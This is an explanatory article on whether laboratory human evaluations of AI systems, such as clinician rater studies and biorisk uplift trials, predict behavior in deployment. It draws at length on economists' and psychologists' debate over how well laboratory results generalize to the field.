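# Do Laboratory Human Evaluations of AI Predict Behavior in Deployment?

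## What human evaluations measure and what they are meant to predict

In a human evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, people judge the system's output or use the system to do a task. Developers run these evaluations before they release a new model or change an existing one, because automated tests do not involve the people who will use it. In a laboratory human evaluation, the researcher recruits the participants and sets the conditions, and the participants know that they are in a study. In deployment, people use the released system for their own purposes. Developers and regulators value laboratory results mainly as predictions of what will happen in deployment. Economists and psychologists have long disputed how far to trust predictions from the laboratory, and the same dispute has more recently arisen about AI.

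### Rater studies and controlled user trials

In a rater study, people score a model's outputs or compare the outputs of several models. In one that OpenAI ran and described in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 ChatGPT responses to serious mental health situations. They found 39 to 52 percent fewer undesired responses from a new version of GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o, depending on the topic. The experts agreed on whether a response was acceptable 71 to 77 percent of the time. OpenAI presents the ratings as evidence for an update to ChatGPT's default model, which it deployed on October 3, 2025, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI also assesses new models before release, using evaluations it built with the same network of clinicians.

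A controlled user trial randomly assigns people to work with or without an AI system, or with different systems, and measures what they do. A human uplift study is a trial that aims to measure how much access to AI changes people's performance on a task. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running such studies. The studies they discussed had from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110, and biology was the most common subject.

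Anthropic has run several controlled trials of whether its Claude models help people plan to acquire biological weapons. In the design described in Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring such a weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefense experts graded the plans. The groups had only 8 to 10 people each, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), but participants with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher than the control group and made substantially fewer critical errors. Anthropic released that model under stricter protections, including filters against a narrow class of dangerous requests. It called the step precautionary because it could no longer confidently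 rule out, based on its evaluations, that the model could help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons.

In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a September 2026 document about the models' testing, Anthropic still lists uplift trials among the evidence for its risk assessments. It adds that it may skip the trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change the assessment.

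### The model, its users and the outcome

A developer may want an evaluation to predict what the model does, what people do with it, or what happens to them as a result. These are separate forecasts. The clinicians' ratings at OpenAI cover only the model's replies, as do the company's deployment figures. OpenAI estimates that the update cut unsatisfactory responses in mental health conversations by 65 percent in deployment. Comparing that figure with the clinicians' 39 percent for the same topic doesn't test the forecast, because the 65 percent is relative to an August version of GPT-5 and the 39 percent is relative to GPT-4o. Neither figure measures whether a user in crisis then called a helpline or got better.

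A test can accurately measure what a model knows without predicting what people will accomplish with it. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to only a small number of partners in 2026, scored 0.574 on a set of virology questions with images, while human experts averaged 0.221. In its system card for the model, Anthropic reports a trial in which biologists with doctoral-level training had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. The 12 participants who worked with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and the best protocol had two, so none of the protocols would have worked. The model's score on the questions showed that it knows a great deal of virology, but it would have been a mistake to predict from that score that a biologist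 using the model would produce a working protocol.

The trial itself has a similar limit. Participants with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the internet-only group, and better ones on average than participants with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, who averaged 6.6 critical failures. But if the outcome of interest is a recovered virus, four critical failures and seven come to the same thing. The rubric score is a proxy outcome, a quantity that researchers measure in place of the one that matters. Anthropic itself warns that a large gap between protocol and execution would remain even after a perfect score. (Its decision to withhold the model from general release rested on the model's hacking abilities, not on this trial.)

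A little evidence comes from real laboratory work. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot in which some participants carried out basic biology procedures with Claude's help and others with the internet alone. Anthropic found no sign of uplift, and both groups did surprisingly well. The pilot had eight participants, easy procedures and a model that is now old, so it provides almost no evidence about current systems. But it suggests that an advantage on paper can disappear in practice because people without AI manage anyway.

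### Treatment effects and validity

The quantity that a controlled user trial estimates is usually an average treatment effect. Take one programmer and one task. The task would take a certain time with the AI system and a certain time without it, and the difference is the effect of the system for that programmer. Nobody can observe this difference, because the programmer does the task only once. List (2026), in *Don’t Give Up on Lab Experiments*, uses the standard notation, in which the effect for person *i* is

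τᵢ = Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0),

where Yᵢ(1) is the person's outcome with the treatment and Yᵢ(0) the outcome without it. The average treatment effect is the mean of τᵢ over a particular population in a particular setting. Random assignment makes it possible to estimate this mean. If chance alone decides who gets the system, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, so the difference between their mean outcomes is an estimate of the mean effect.

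Suppose three programmers would each need ten hours for a job without AI, and six, nine and twelve hours with it. The individual effects are −4, −1 and +2 hours, so the system saves an hour on average but slows one programmer by two hours. If that programmer stays out of the study, the average saving rises to two and a half hours, although the system is the same. An average treatment effect therefore depends on the population and setting as much as on the product. The lab-field gap is the difference between an effect in a laboratory evaluation and the same effect in deployment.

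*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that the word "uplift" implies an improvement, whereas a treatment effect can be positive, negative or nil, and that leading AI organizations define the word in conflicting ways. Paskov and colleagues keep it as the accepted label but call it a misnomer, citing a trial by the research organization METR in which AI access did not improve programmers' performance.

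Researchers group the ways a trial can mislead under three headings. One is internal validity, which is how well the study supports a causal claim about its own participants. List gives four conditions for it: assignment must be random, participants must receive the treatment assigned to them, the researcher must measure outcomes without selective dropout, and the treatment must be the same for everyone, with no spillover between participants. Several of these are harder to meet in trials of AI. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues remarked that a member of an internet-only group can open a chatbot in another window, which is much easier than getting hold of the pill in a drug trial. A developer can also update the model halfway through a three-month study without telling anyone.

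Construct validity is the degree to which what a study manipulates and measures matches what it is meant to study. In the 2026 round of TREC, a long-running series of shared tests for search technology, assessors compared answers from two systems side by side. The organizers turned the votes into Bradley–Terry ratings, which estimate the strength of each system that best fits the votes. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) reports that one system was rated well ahead, at 1,212.8 against 1,062.7, and won on 13 of 17 topics, but the other scored higher on a strict rubric for how much of the required content an answer covered. Seventeen topics are few, and the preference in a second batch was statistically inconclusive. Still, both measurements may be accurate, but if the construct is "the better answer", they cannot both be measuring it.

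External validity is the degree to which an effect holds for other people, contexts and outcomes. Whether it holds at later times matters too. One interviewee in the study by Paskov and colleagues complained that people conflate two questions: how well users can do a task with AI now, and how well they would do it a few years after the model's launch, once they had become much better at using AI. Trials measure how well users do now, even though release decisions often depend on how well they will do later.

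Randomization helps only with internal validity. An internally valid trial can still predict deployment poorly if it measures the wrong outcome, or if its participants or setting differ from those in deployment. These problems need different remedies, since a better outcome measure does not make a sample more representative.

### Four experimental designs

Economists have a standard scheme for judging how close a study comes to ordinary life. Harrison and List's *Field Experiments* (2004) proposes six factors for assessing how much field context an experiment has: the subject pool, the information subjects bring, the commodity, the task or trading rules, the stakes and the environment. It also argues that an apparent control in the laboratory may reduce control if it is artificial to the person or the task, so field experiments are not just laboratory experiments with less control. List's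 recent paper organizes the four Harrison and List designs by who takes part, in what setting, and whether they know about the study, and uses those differences to build a formal account of the gap between laboratory and field.

| Design | Who takes part | Setting | Do they know? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiment | People who are convenient to recruit | Constructed by the researcher | Yes | Paid raters comparing answers |
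| Artefactual field experiment | People from the population of interest | Constructed by the researcher | Yes | Doctors working on written cases |
| Framed field experiment | People from the population of interest | Their natural tasks and stakes | Yes | Programmers doing their own work in a trial |
| Natural field experiment | People from the population of interest | Their ordinary activity | No | A silent A/B test on a live product |

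Studies with paid raters are the clearest example of laboratory evaluation. For *ATune* (2026), a study of automatic photo retouching, 157 people on a crowdsourcing platform compared pairs of edits and answered "Which image is better?" a total of 9,253 times. They preferred ATune's edits to those of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 54.3 percent of the votes that were not ties. The photographs were random samples from test sets, and no rater had to keep or use the edit they chose. In List's classification, a stylized task run online on Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants, is still a laboratory experiment with a different convenience sample, not a field experiment.

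Doctors who diagnose written cases with an AI system's help bring real clinical experience to the study, but they do not see a patient. Whether a study with professional participants counts as laboratory evidence depends on the question. The clinicians' ratings of ChatGPT's replies are still laboratory evidence about how people in distress will respond to a chatbot, because most of those people are not clinicians. Gneezy and Imas, in *Lab in the Field*, object to classifying a study as a field experiment on the basis of its population alone. They consider a standard experiment on a representative sample in the researchers' own laboratory to be a laboratory experiment.

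Programmers in a framed field experiment work on their own projects with their usual tools, and the results affect their own code, but they have agreed to take part and know that someone is measuring them. Some rater studies also come closer to ordinary use. On Code Arena, a public website, users submit their own requests, two anonymous models each build a website, and the user votes for one. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) draws on 6,858 of these comparisons. The study falls between a laboratory experiment and a framed field experiment, because the requests are the users' own but people do not ordinarily use a coding model by choosing between two anonymous websites.

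In an A/B test, a company gives a random share of its users a different version of a product and compares what the groups do. When the users do not know about the test, it is a natural field experiment. A chatbot company could route a tenth of its accounts to a new model and count how many people come back the following week. That would remove the artificial task and the awareness of being in a study, but the choice of measure would still be a problem, because people can come back without being better off. The result also would not necessarily apply to other users or later years. In List's example, a retailer that runs a test on its Atlanta customers in 2026 learns about those customers, not about customers in Phoenix in 2030.

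A live test also requires that some of the public already have the system, so it can inform a decision to widen a release but not the decision to begin one. Live tests cannot be run for the gravest risks, because researchers cannot recruit actual malicious actors and no responsible developer would give unsuspecting users a model without safeguards to see what happened. Trials on biological weapons therefore have to use participants who stand in for malicious actors in a constructed setting.

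## The argument that laboratory results may not carry over

By the early 2000s, economists were using laboratory games to argue that generosity and fairness matter in a wide range of real markets. Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, objected that a laboratory changes the balance between people's motives, so an effect measured there may not be the same size elsewhere. They did not deny that people care about others or claim that the experiments were badly run.

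### Money and doing the right thing

The argument starts from the premise that a choice affects a person in two ways. It changes her wealth, and it lets her act well or badly by her own lights. Levitt and List write the utility of person *i* as a sum:

Uᵢ(a, v, n, s) = Mᵢ(a, v, n, s) + Wᵢ(a, v)

Here *a* is the action, *v* the stakes, *n* the strength of the social norm against the action and *s* the degree of scrutiny. W is the payoff from wealth and M the moral payoff. If a choice has no moral side, such as the choice between a stock fund and a bond fund, M drops out and the person picks whatever pays best. Otherwise she gives up some money to behave better, and she gives up more if the norm is stronger or if more people are watching. For example, a traveler leaves a tip at a restaurant she will never return to, and she probably leaves a bigger one if she is on a first date.

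The next premise is that scrutiny, context, stakes and selection all shift this balance. Higher stakes usually make money count for more. Context includes habits and norms that people bring with them and the researcher does not control. When researchers ran a public goods game among the Orma, a small-scale society, the players likened it to *harambee*, their local collection for a road or a school, and gave generously. Selection matters because people differ in how much they care about acting well, and a study may attract people who care more, or less, than most.

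Laboratories also differ from most markets in all four respects. Participants know that a researcher is recording what they do, choose from a short list of options that the researcher wrote, play for small sums, and have volunteered. In a financial market, the sums are large and the traders are anonymous. Levitt and List remark that a successful trader is very unlikely to find the losing party and share the profit, although people routinely do the equivalent in experiments.

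Magnitudes measured in the laboratory therefore may not carry over to other settings, though they might. The model also predicts that the laboratory will overstate good behavior compared with places where nobody is watching, and understate it compared with places where people feel more closely watched, such as a television studio or a room with their own children in it.

### The dictator game

In a dictator game, the researcher gives one player a sum of money, and that player decides how much to pass to a second player, who has no say. In an early version, from 1986, students could split $20 evenly with another student or keep $18 of it, and about three in four chose the even split. *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics* (Al-Ubaydli and List, 2013) reports that in later versions with real money, more than 60 percent of players usually give something, and the average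 gift is about 20 percent of the sum. Since players earn nothing by giving, many economists took the gifts as a measure of altruism, and some used the amounts to estimate models of how much people care about fairness.

How much players give depends heavily on the set-up. When Hoffman, McCabe, Shachat and Smith ran the game in the ordinary way in 1994, 22 of 48 players (46 percent) gave at least $3 out of $10. When the experimenter could not tell who had given what, only 12 of 77 (16 percent) gave that much. Levitt and List add that two other teams later collected data that cast doubt on this result, and that elaborate anonymity may itself suggest to players that the experimenter expects them to be selfish.

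The most extreme laboratory result comes from Cherry, Frykblom and Shogren in 2002. Their players earned the money and then divided it under full anonymity, and List reports that over 95 percent gave nothing. The ordinary game has neither of these features, so the result does not separate the effect of anonymity from people's reluctance to give away money they had worked for.

Other researchers changed the options or the stakes. If players may either give money or take up to $10 from the other person, they give little. Someone who gives $2 when the least generous option is to give nothing may keep everything when taking is also allowed. Lazear, Malmendier and Weber let people avoid the game altogether, and concluded that most of those who share do so without really wanting to, since some would pay to get out of it. Raising the sum from $10 to $100 cut the median offer from 40 to 20 percent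 in one experiment, but another found no perceptible difference between $10 and $40.

Winking and Mizer built a laboratory version and a field version of the game that differed, as nearly as they could manage, only in whether people knew they were in an experiment. According to Al-Ubaydli and List, participants in the laboratory gave substantial amounts, while every participant in the field kept all the money. The people who kept the money may still be generous in other ways, such as volunteering their time. But anyone using these games to forecast giving outside the laboratory would have had several very different figures to choose from, with no obvious way to choose among them.

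Dictator game results have limited relevance to AI trials because most of them concern the level of a behavior, whereas a controlled user trial estimates the difference between two groups, which scrutiny is less likely to distort. If being watched adds ten points to everyone's score, with or without the AI system, the increase cancels out when the researcher subtracts one group's mean from the other's. Scrutiny distorts the estimated effect only if it affects the two groups differently, for instance because people who know they are being studied check the AI's suggestions more carefully than they otherwise would. Levitt and List also expect their argument to apply most strongly to choices with a large moral component, and correcting a spreadsheet has very little. However, participant selection and a restricted set of options can change results even when M is zero.

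### Replies and counter-replies

The experimental economist Colin Camerer replied to Levitt and List in *The Promise and Success of Lab–Field Generalizability in Experimental Economics*, a chapter of the *Handbook of experimental economic methodology*. Camerer distinguishes a policy view, on which experiments should forecast what will happen in a particular place, from a science view, on which they should uncover general principles. On the science view, he writes, whether the laboratory generalizes to the field is "both irrelevant and often unknowable and distracting." Kessler and Vesterlund (2015) quote this in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments* and disagree. They argue that a principle that holds only in the setting where it was found is not general, so even a purely scientific experiment should tell us something about other settings. Either way, generalization matters to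 AI developers, because they test a system before release to forecast how it will behave, as on Camerer's policy view.

Camerer also argues that most of the features that might keep laboratory results from carrying over are not inherent to laboratories. Researchers can raise the stakes, recruit professionals or make the task more realistic to match a field setting. The only feature he treats as fixed is that participants know they are being observed, which US rules on human subjects require. Even this does not always distinguish the laboratory from the field, since Levitt and List had conceded that people in some field settings are watched more closely.

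Al-Ubaydli and List reply that the option to decline is a second fixed feature, since a researcher who tells people about a study has to offer it. Those who take part may be the ones who expect to gain most. To address this, Camerer suggests statistical models of who takes part, higher payments for showing up, and groups in which nearly everyone participates. Al-Ubaydli and List think these remedies would fail in many of the settings economists study, although they acknowledge that they found little sign of selection in their own framed field experiments.

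Camerer claims that no replicated evidence shows laboratory data failing to match the central features of field data when researchers have deliberately matched the two settings closely. Al-Ubaydli and List answer with several studies in which people behaved better when observed. The two sides also interpret some of the same data differently, including data from List's experiment with sports-card dealers. Camerer's claim is hard to refute because whenever a laboratory study and a field study disagree, a defender can say that the settings were not matched closely enough. Requiring a close match also makes the claim less useful for forecasting, since before a release nobody knows every feature of deployment that the laboratory would have to match.

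Armin Falk and James Heckman objected from another direction in 2009. They treat an outcome Y as a function of all its causes, Y = f(X₁, X₂, …, X_N), and ask when the effect of changing X₁ will be the same size in a new setting, where the other causes have different values. As Kessler and Vesterlund explain, this requires the function to be separable and linear in X₁:

Y = bX₁ + h(X₂, …, X_N)

In that case a one-unit change in X₁ always changes Y by *b*. If the first term were bX₁X₂ instead, doubling X₂ would double the effect of X₁. Separability is an assumption about the world, and Falk and Heckman consider it no more plausible for a field experiment than for a laboratory one.

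Al-Ubaydli and List answer that separability is necessary only for predictions about distant settings. If effects change continuously as conditions change, any experiment is a guide to settings very similar to its own. Field experiments have an advantage here because the settings most similar to theirs are other natural settings rather than laboratories. The advantage may be small, however, because continuity alone does not tell a researcher how similar another setting has to be for a result to carry over.

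Kessler and Vesterlund think much of the dispute is about the wrong question. Most laboratory studies aim to find the direction of an effect, and direction carries over under much weaker conditions than size does. The outcome must always move in the same direction as the cause being studied increases, and other causes must not reverse that relationship. Levitt and List agree that qualitative findings probably generalize, so the two sides are close on this point.

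The direction of an effect does sometimes reverse between the laboratory and the field. In laboratory experiments, charity auctions in which losing bidders also pay raised more money than other fundraising methods. In the field they raised less, because potential donors stayed out of the auction, which the laboratory participants could not do. Dutch auctions, in which the price falls until somebody accepts it, brought in less than sealed-bid auctions in the laboratory but more in a field study. Katok and Kwasnica traced the difference to how fast the price fell. It had fallen by roughly 1 or 2 percent of its maximum every second in the laboratory, and by about 5 percent a day in the field. When they slowed the fall in a laboratory, Dutch auctions brought in more there too.

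Kessler and Vesterlund conclude that the laboratory method was not at fault in these cases, because the original experiments had left out an important feature of the field setting. That is a fair defense of the method, but a charity that relied on the early experiments would still have lost money. Knowing the direction of an effect is also not enough when a decision depends on its size. A developer deciding whether a model gives dangerous help to malicious users has to know how much the model helps them.

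### List's model of the gap

List's 2026 model turns the dispute into a single equation for the lab-field gap. In simplified notation, a person's utility is a weighted average:

U = (1 − ψ) × π + ψ × M

In List's model, π is the market payoff, M is the payoff from acting well or looking good, and ψ is the weight on M, between 0 and 1. The key assumption is that ψ is higher when people know they are being studied. Scrutiny therefore changes how much the moral payoff counts, whereas in the 2007 model it changed the payoff itself.

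In a made-up example, a player in a dictator game can keep $10 or give $2 of it away. Giving is worth 6 units of M and keeping is worth none. Keeping yields 10(1 − ψ) and giving yields 8(1 − ψ) + 6ψ, so she gives whenever ψ is above one quarter. If her ψ is 0.4 under observation in the laboratory and 0.1 elsewhere, she will give only in the laboratory, although each choice brings her the same money and the same M in both places.

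The model also describes who joins a study. Let *p* be the chance of receiving the treatment, C the cost of taking part and R the reward for showing up. A person joins if

p × (expected utility with the treatment) + (1 − p) × (utility without it) − C + R ≥ utility of doing something else.

People who expect to gain more from the treatment are more likely to join, and people with better uses for their time are less likely to. A higher reward, or a better chance of getting the treatment, draws in some people who expect to gain less. This self-selection does not occur in a natural field experiment, because nobody is asked whether to take part.

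The gap between the laboratory effect and the effect in the field setting is then a sum of four terms:

τ(lab) − τ(field) = Δ(population) + Δ(environment) + Δ(awareness) + Δ(participation)

The population term comes from studying people who are easy to recruit instead of the relevant people. The environment term comes from the constructed task, menu and stakes, and the awareness term comes from the higher weight on M. The participation term arises because only some of those invited take part. Laboratory experiments have all four terms. Artefactual field experiments recruit the relevant people, which removes the population term. Framed field experiments remove both the population and environment terms.

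In List's equations, the last step from one design to the next removes two terms, not one as he writes, because people who do not know about a study cannot decline it. Comparing the four designs therefore gives only three differences for four unknowns. To separate awareness from participation, a researcher needs additional data, such as from a natural field experiment that includes both people who earlier agreed to join a study and people who refused.

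### A hypothetical AI trial

In an invented example, an insurer wants to know whether an AI assistant helps its staff assess claims, and it scores accuracy from 0 to 100. In the laboratory, student volunteers assess prepared claims, and those with the assistant score 12 points higher than those without it. The insurer then runs the other three designs.

| Design | What changes from the row above | Effect of the assistant |
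|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiment | (starting point) | 12 points |
| Artefactual field experiment | Claims staff replace the students | 10 points |
| Framed field experiment | Staff assess their own incoming claims | 6 points |
| Natural field experiment | Staff do not know about the study and cannot decline it | 3 points |

Staff already know some of what the assistant tells the students, which accounts for 2 points. Real claims arrive with documents missing, which removes another 4. The last step removes 3 points. Suppose 2 of these were due to awareness, because staff who knew about the study read the suggestions more carefully, and 1 to participation, because the volunteers were the people the assistant suited best. The gap is then 2 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 9 points, and the laboratory figure is four times the field figure.

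The environment term could plausibly be the largest. List cites Huber and colleagues, who randomly assigned thousands of people to different experimental designs, all meant to test whether competition affects moral behavior. Results varied between designs by about 1.6 times the average sampling error. Holzmeister and colleagues examined 86 studies of this kind of variation and found that differences in design and analysis mattered more than differences in population.

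If the students in the insurer's trial had been unable to tell good suggestions from bad ones and had gained only 3 points, the laboratory result would have matched the field result exactly. The population term would be 3 − 10 = −7, and the other terms would still add up to 7. The laboratory would be no more realistic than before, but its errors would cancel. If the insurer then tried to improve the trial by recruiting its own staff and changed nothing else, its forecast would rise from 3 points to 10, while the field result would still be 3.

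Opposite errors may also have cancelled in a study that List ran in open-air markets, where some sellers had secretly agreed on prices. Al-Ubaydli and List report that sellers who did not know about the experiment undercut the agreed price more often than sellers in any of the framed field experiments. Bare laboratory sessions with neutral instructions came closest to the overall rate of cheating, though nobody has shown that this was due to errors cancelling out. Still, making the experiments more realistic in some respects did not bring their results closer to sellers' behavior in the field.

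The equation is also misleading if the conditions interact, because the size of each term then depends on the other conditions. Suppose the insurer in the trial with the 12-point laboratory effect also gave real claims to students, who gained 5 points from the assistant.

| | Prepared claims | Real claims |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 12 points | 5 points |
| Claims staff | 10 points | 6 points |

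If the insurer changes the people first and the claims second, the population term is 2 and the environment term is 4. If it changes the claims first, the environment term is 7 and the population term is −1. The effect falls from 12 points to 6 in either order, but using students exaggerates it in the first order and understates it in the second. There is therefore no single figure for how much of the gap is due to the students. Averaging the two orders gives a population term of 0.5 and an environment term of 5.5, but that is only a convention.

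Levitt and List expected their factors to interact, but said that how much they do so is an open empirical question. In their example, people forgive shoplifting much more readily than the embezzlement of millions, so breaking a norm is morally worse when the stakes are higher. Such interactions make it risky to borrow a correction from another study, because a rule such as "subtract two points if the participants are students" works only if the tasks and other conditions are like those in the study that produced it.

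### Why a field result is also local

Suppose the insurer trusts only the natural field experiment. The 3-point effect in that experiment is an average for this insurer's staff, working on its own claims with that version of the assistant. List's equation compares designs within one setting and has no term for differences between insurers. The firm may itself be a convenience sample, for example if it agreed to the experiment because its managers were already keen on AI. List treats generalizing to another place or time as a separate problem, which no choice among the four designs can solve.

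Kessler and Vesterlund describe two field studies that show how much results can change between markets. List found that sports-card sellers charged women more because they used a buyer's sex to guess what the buyer would pay. Castillo and colleagues found the same kind of statistical discrimination in taxi-fare bargaining in Lima, Peru, but there men got the worse deal because they were willing to pay more for a ride. Someone who knew only that women paid more for cards would have predicted the wrong result in Lima. They could have predicted correctly if they had also known that sellers charge more to whichever group will pay more, and had found out which group that was.

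Levitt and List therefore hold that predicting behavior in a new setting requires a theory, whether the data come from the field or the laboratory, and that laboratory experiments are often the better way to test one. The insurer's field result does not show why the effect is so small. Staff may be ignoring the assistant, or they may be following it even when it is wrong. A researcher can find out which in a laboratory by varying the quality of the suggestions while keeping the claims the same. This matters to the next insurer, because training staff to rely more on the assistant would help in the first case and do harm in the second.

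## How often laboratory findings have held in the field

Psychologists and economists have studied many effects inside and outside the laboratory, so we can check how often the results agreed. Whether two results agree depends on what the laboratory result was meant to predict.

### Four grades of prediction

Suppose a law firm tests drafting assistants in a laboratory before buying one. It may only want to know the direction of the effect, meaning whether an assistant will save its lawyers time. It needs a ranking if it has to choose among several assistants, and the size of the saving to decide how much to pay. It needs an absolute level, such as how long a contract will take with the assistant, to plan how many lawyers to hire.

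Researchers often summarize the agreement between laboratory and field results with a correlation, written *r*. It is 1 when the two sets of results, plotted against each other, lie exactly on a rising straight line, as in this invented example, and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

| Assistant | Minutes saved per contract in the laboratory | Minutes saved per contract at the firm |
|---|---|---|
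| A | 10 | 2 |
| B | 20 | 4 |
| C | 30 | 6 |
| D | 40 | 8 |

The laboratory results matched the field results in direction and ranking, but every saving was five times as large in the laboratory as in the field. If assistant D cost as much per contract as 20 minutes of a lawyer's time, the firm would buy it based on the laboratory results and lose money.

Laboratory and field results can correlate perfectly even when the laboratory gets the direction of some effects wrong. If each assistant saved 22 minutes less at the firm than in the laboratory, the savings at the firm would be −12, −2, 8 and 18 minutes. The correlation would still be 1, although two of the assistants would slow the lawyers down. A forecast can also be right about the time saved but wrong about the total time. An assistant might save 8 minutes in both places, but if a contract takes 60 minutes in the laboratory and 90 at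 the firm without the assistant, a forecast of 52 minutes per contract, based on the laboratory, would be 30 minutes too low.

### The record in psychology

In 1999 the psychologists Craig Anderson, James Lindsay and Brad Bushman compared laboratory and field results for 38 effects, such as the effect of anonymity on aggression, using data from 21 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many earlier ones). The laboratory and field results had a correlation of 0.73, and the psychologists concluded that the psychological laboratory had been finding truth, not triviality. *Revisiting Truth or Triviality* (Mitchell, 2012) repeated the comparison with 217 pairs of results from 82 meta-analyses and found a correlation of 0.64, or 0.71 without one extreme pair.

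These correlations are high, but they mostly measure how similarly the laboratory and field effects rank. The difference between the two effects in each pair is more useful for comparing their sizes. Mitchell measured every effect on a scale from −1 to 1, where psychologists usually call 0.1 small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. The average effect was 0.17 both in the laboratory and in the field, so laboratory effects were not too large overall. But the differences had a standard deviation of 0.18, as large as the average effect. If the differences follow a bell curve, a laboratory effect of 0.17 would often go with a field effect anywhere from zero to twice that size.

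The direction of effects held up better. Of 215 laboratory effects, 30 (14 percent) had the opposite sign in the field. In Mitchell's figures, this rate varied widely by subject area and by the size of the laboratory effect.

| Group of effects | Pairs | Correlation | Share that changed sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 216 | 0.71 | 14% |
| Industrial–organizational psychology (people at work) | 72 | 0.89 | 3% |
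| Personality psychology | 22 | 0.83 | 5% |
| Social psychology | 80 | 0.53 | 26% |
| Small laboratory effects | 112 | 0.47 | 23% |
| Medium laboratory effects | 66 | 0.56 | 6% |
| Large laboratory effects | 38 | 0.83 | 3% |

Without the studies of people at work, the overall correlation drops to 0.55. Social psychology's record is weaker partly because social psychologists study more small effects, and chance error in either the laboratory or the field estimate can change the sign of an effect close to zero. But even among small effects alone, the correlation was 0.53 for work psychology and 0.30 for social psychology.

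Subfield averages are also a poor guide to particular topics. Laboratory studies of sex differences correlated with field results at only 0.28. Within work psychology, the correlation was 0.97 for studies of organizational behavior and 0.74 for studies of performance evaluation. Leadership research reversed the usual order, with a correlation of 0.93 for meta-analyses led by social psychologists and 0.63 for those led by work psychologists, though these figures rest on only 7 and 10 pairs. Mitchell also left out one extreme pair, and including it would have cut the correlation for social psychology from 0.53 to 0.29.

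The comparison is also rough because the two averages in each pair come from separate studies, with different participants and often different measures. Some pairs compare imagined offenses with real ones, or groups a researcher created with groups that already existed, and don't involve a field setting at all.

*Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field* (Coppock and Green, 2014) examined social science experiments carried out in parallel in both settings. It found a rank correlation of 0.73 between the lab and field results, close to the figures from psychology. A rank correlation uses only the order of the results, so it would be 1 for the drafting assistants too. Coppock and Green warn that the way researchers pair the studies is ad hoc and may distort the result.

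### Donations and productivity

The correlations in psychology compare effects, but a laboratory can also try to predict which people will behave in a certain way. *Do People Behave in Experiments as in the Field?* (Benz and Meier, 2008) tested this at the University of Zurich, where students decide every semester whether to add donations to their tuition fee. They can give 7 francs to a fund for students in financial difficulty, 5 francs to a fund for foreign students, or both. They decide anonymously at home, and did not know that researchers would study their choices. Benz and Meier gave 99 of these students 12 francs each at the end of a class and asked how much they wanted to pass on to the same two funds.

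The students gave an average of 9.46 francs in class, close to their average of 9.07 francs per semester over the previous two years. But students who had never donated gave 8 francs in class, while those who had always donated the full 12 francs gave only 10.5. Some of these differences may have arisen because students in class could give any amount in half-franc steps, whereas the registration form allowed only all or nothing for each fund, and because the money in class was a gift from the researchers. Still, anyone who used the class to estimate how many students never give would have been badly wrong.

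For individual students, the correlation between giving in class and giving outside it was 0.28 for the two years before the experiment and 0.40 for the two years after. For another 83 students, who could give to charities unconnected with the university, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.25. A correlation of 0.40 accounts for only 16 percent of the variation between people. A student's donations in different semesters were more strongly correlated, at about 0.8. But Benz and Meier point out that psychologists rarely find correlations above 0.3 between a person's behavior in two different situations, whether or not either is a laboratory. By that standard, giving in class predicted giving outside it about as well as behavior in another field setting might have.

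Results from other games are mixed. Benz and Meier report that borrowers in a Peruvian microcredit program who acted in a trustworthy way in a trust game were more likely to repay their loans a year later. In the same study, contributions in a public goods game did not predict repayment. Laury and Taylor likewise found little connection between contributions to an abstract public good in the laboratory and contributions to a real one.

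The best quantitative match between laboratory and field results in economics comes from studies of how much a worker's output changes when a co-worker becomes more productive. Across 34 studies, a 10 percent rise in the co-worker's output raises the worker's own by about 1.2 percent. The average is 1.5 percent in the 11 laboratory studies and 1.1 percent in the 23 field studies, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results therefore agree on the size of the effect, which is more than most defenders of laboratory experiments have asked for.

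However, the two averages could still differ, because the standard errors imply a margin of about 1.3 percentage points either way on the difference between them, which is larger than the effect itself. Individual studies also vary far more than the two averages do. Among tea pickers in Malawi, the same 10 percent rise increased output by only 0.3 percent, while the effect among supermarket cashiers was about five times as large. A laboratory experiment designed to follow up the cashier study found no effect. The pooled laboratory average would have been a poor forecast for the tea estate, although it would have been a fair one for the average workplace.

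### Nudges and missing studies

A published laboratory effect may be larger than a field effect because people behave differently in the two settings, or because the published figure was too high even for the laboratory. The two explanations call for different remedies, and researchers cannot tell them apart by simply comparing published results.

Research on nudges shows how large the second problem can be. A nudge is a small change in how a choice is presented, such as a reminder or a simpler letter, that leaves people's options and financial incentives essentially as they were. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared 26 trials from academic journals with 126 trials by two teams that run nudges for US government agencies. On average, nudges raised the share of people who took the encouraged action by 8.7 percentage points in the academic trials and by 1.4 points in the government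 trials.

DellaVigna and Linos excluded laboratory experiments, so both figures come from field trials and the difference between them is not a lab-field gap. The main difference between the two sets of trials is that DellaVigna and Linos had the government teams' complete records, including the failures, while academics may never write up a trial that found nothing.

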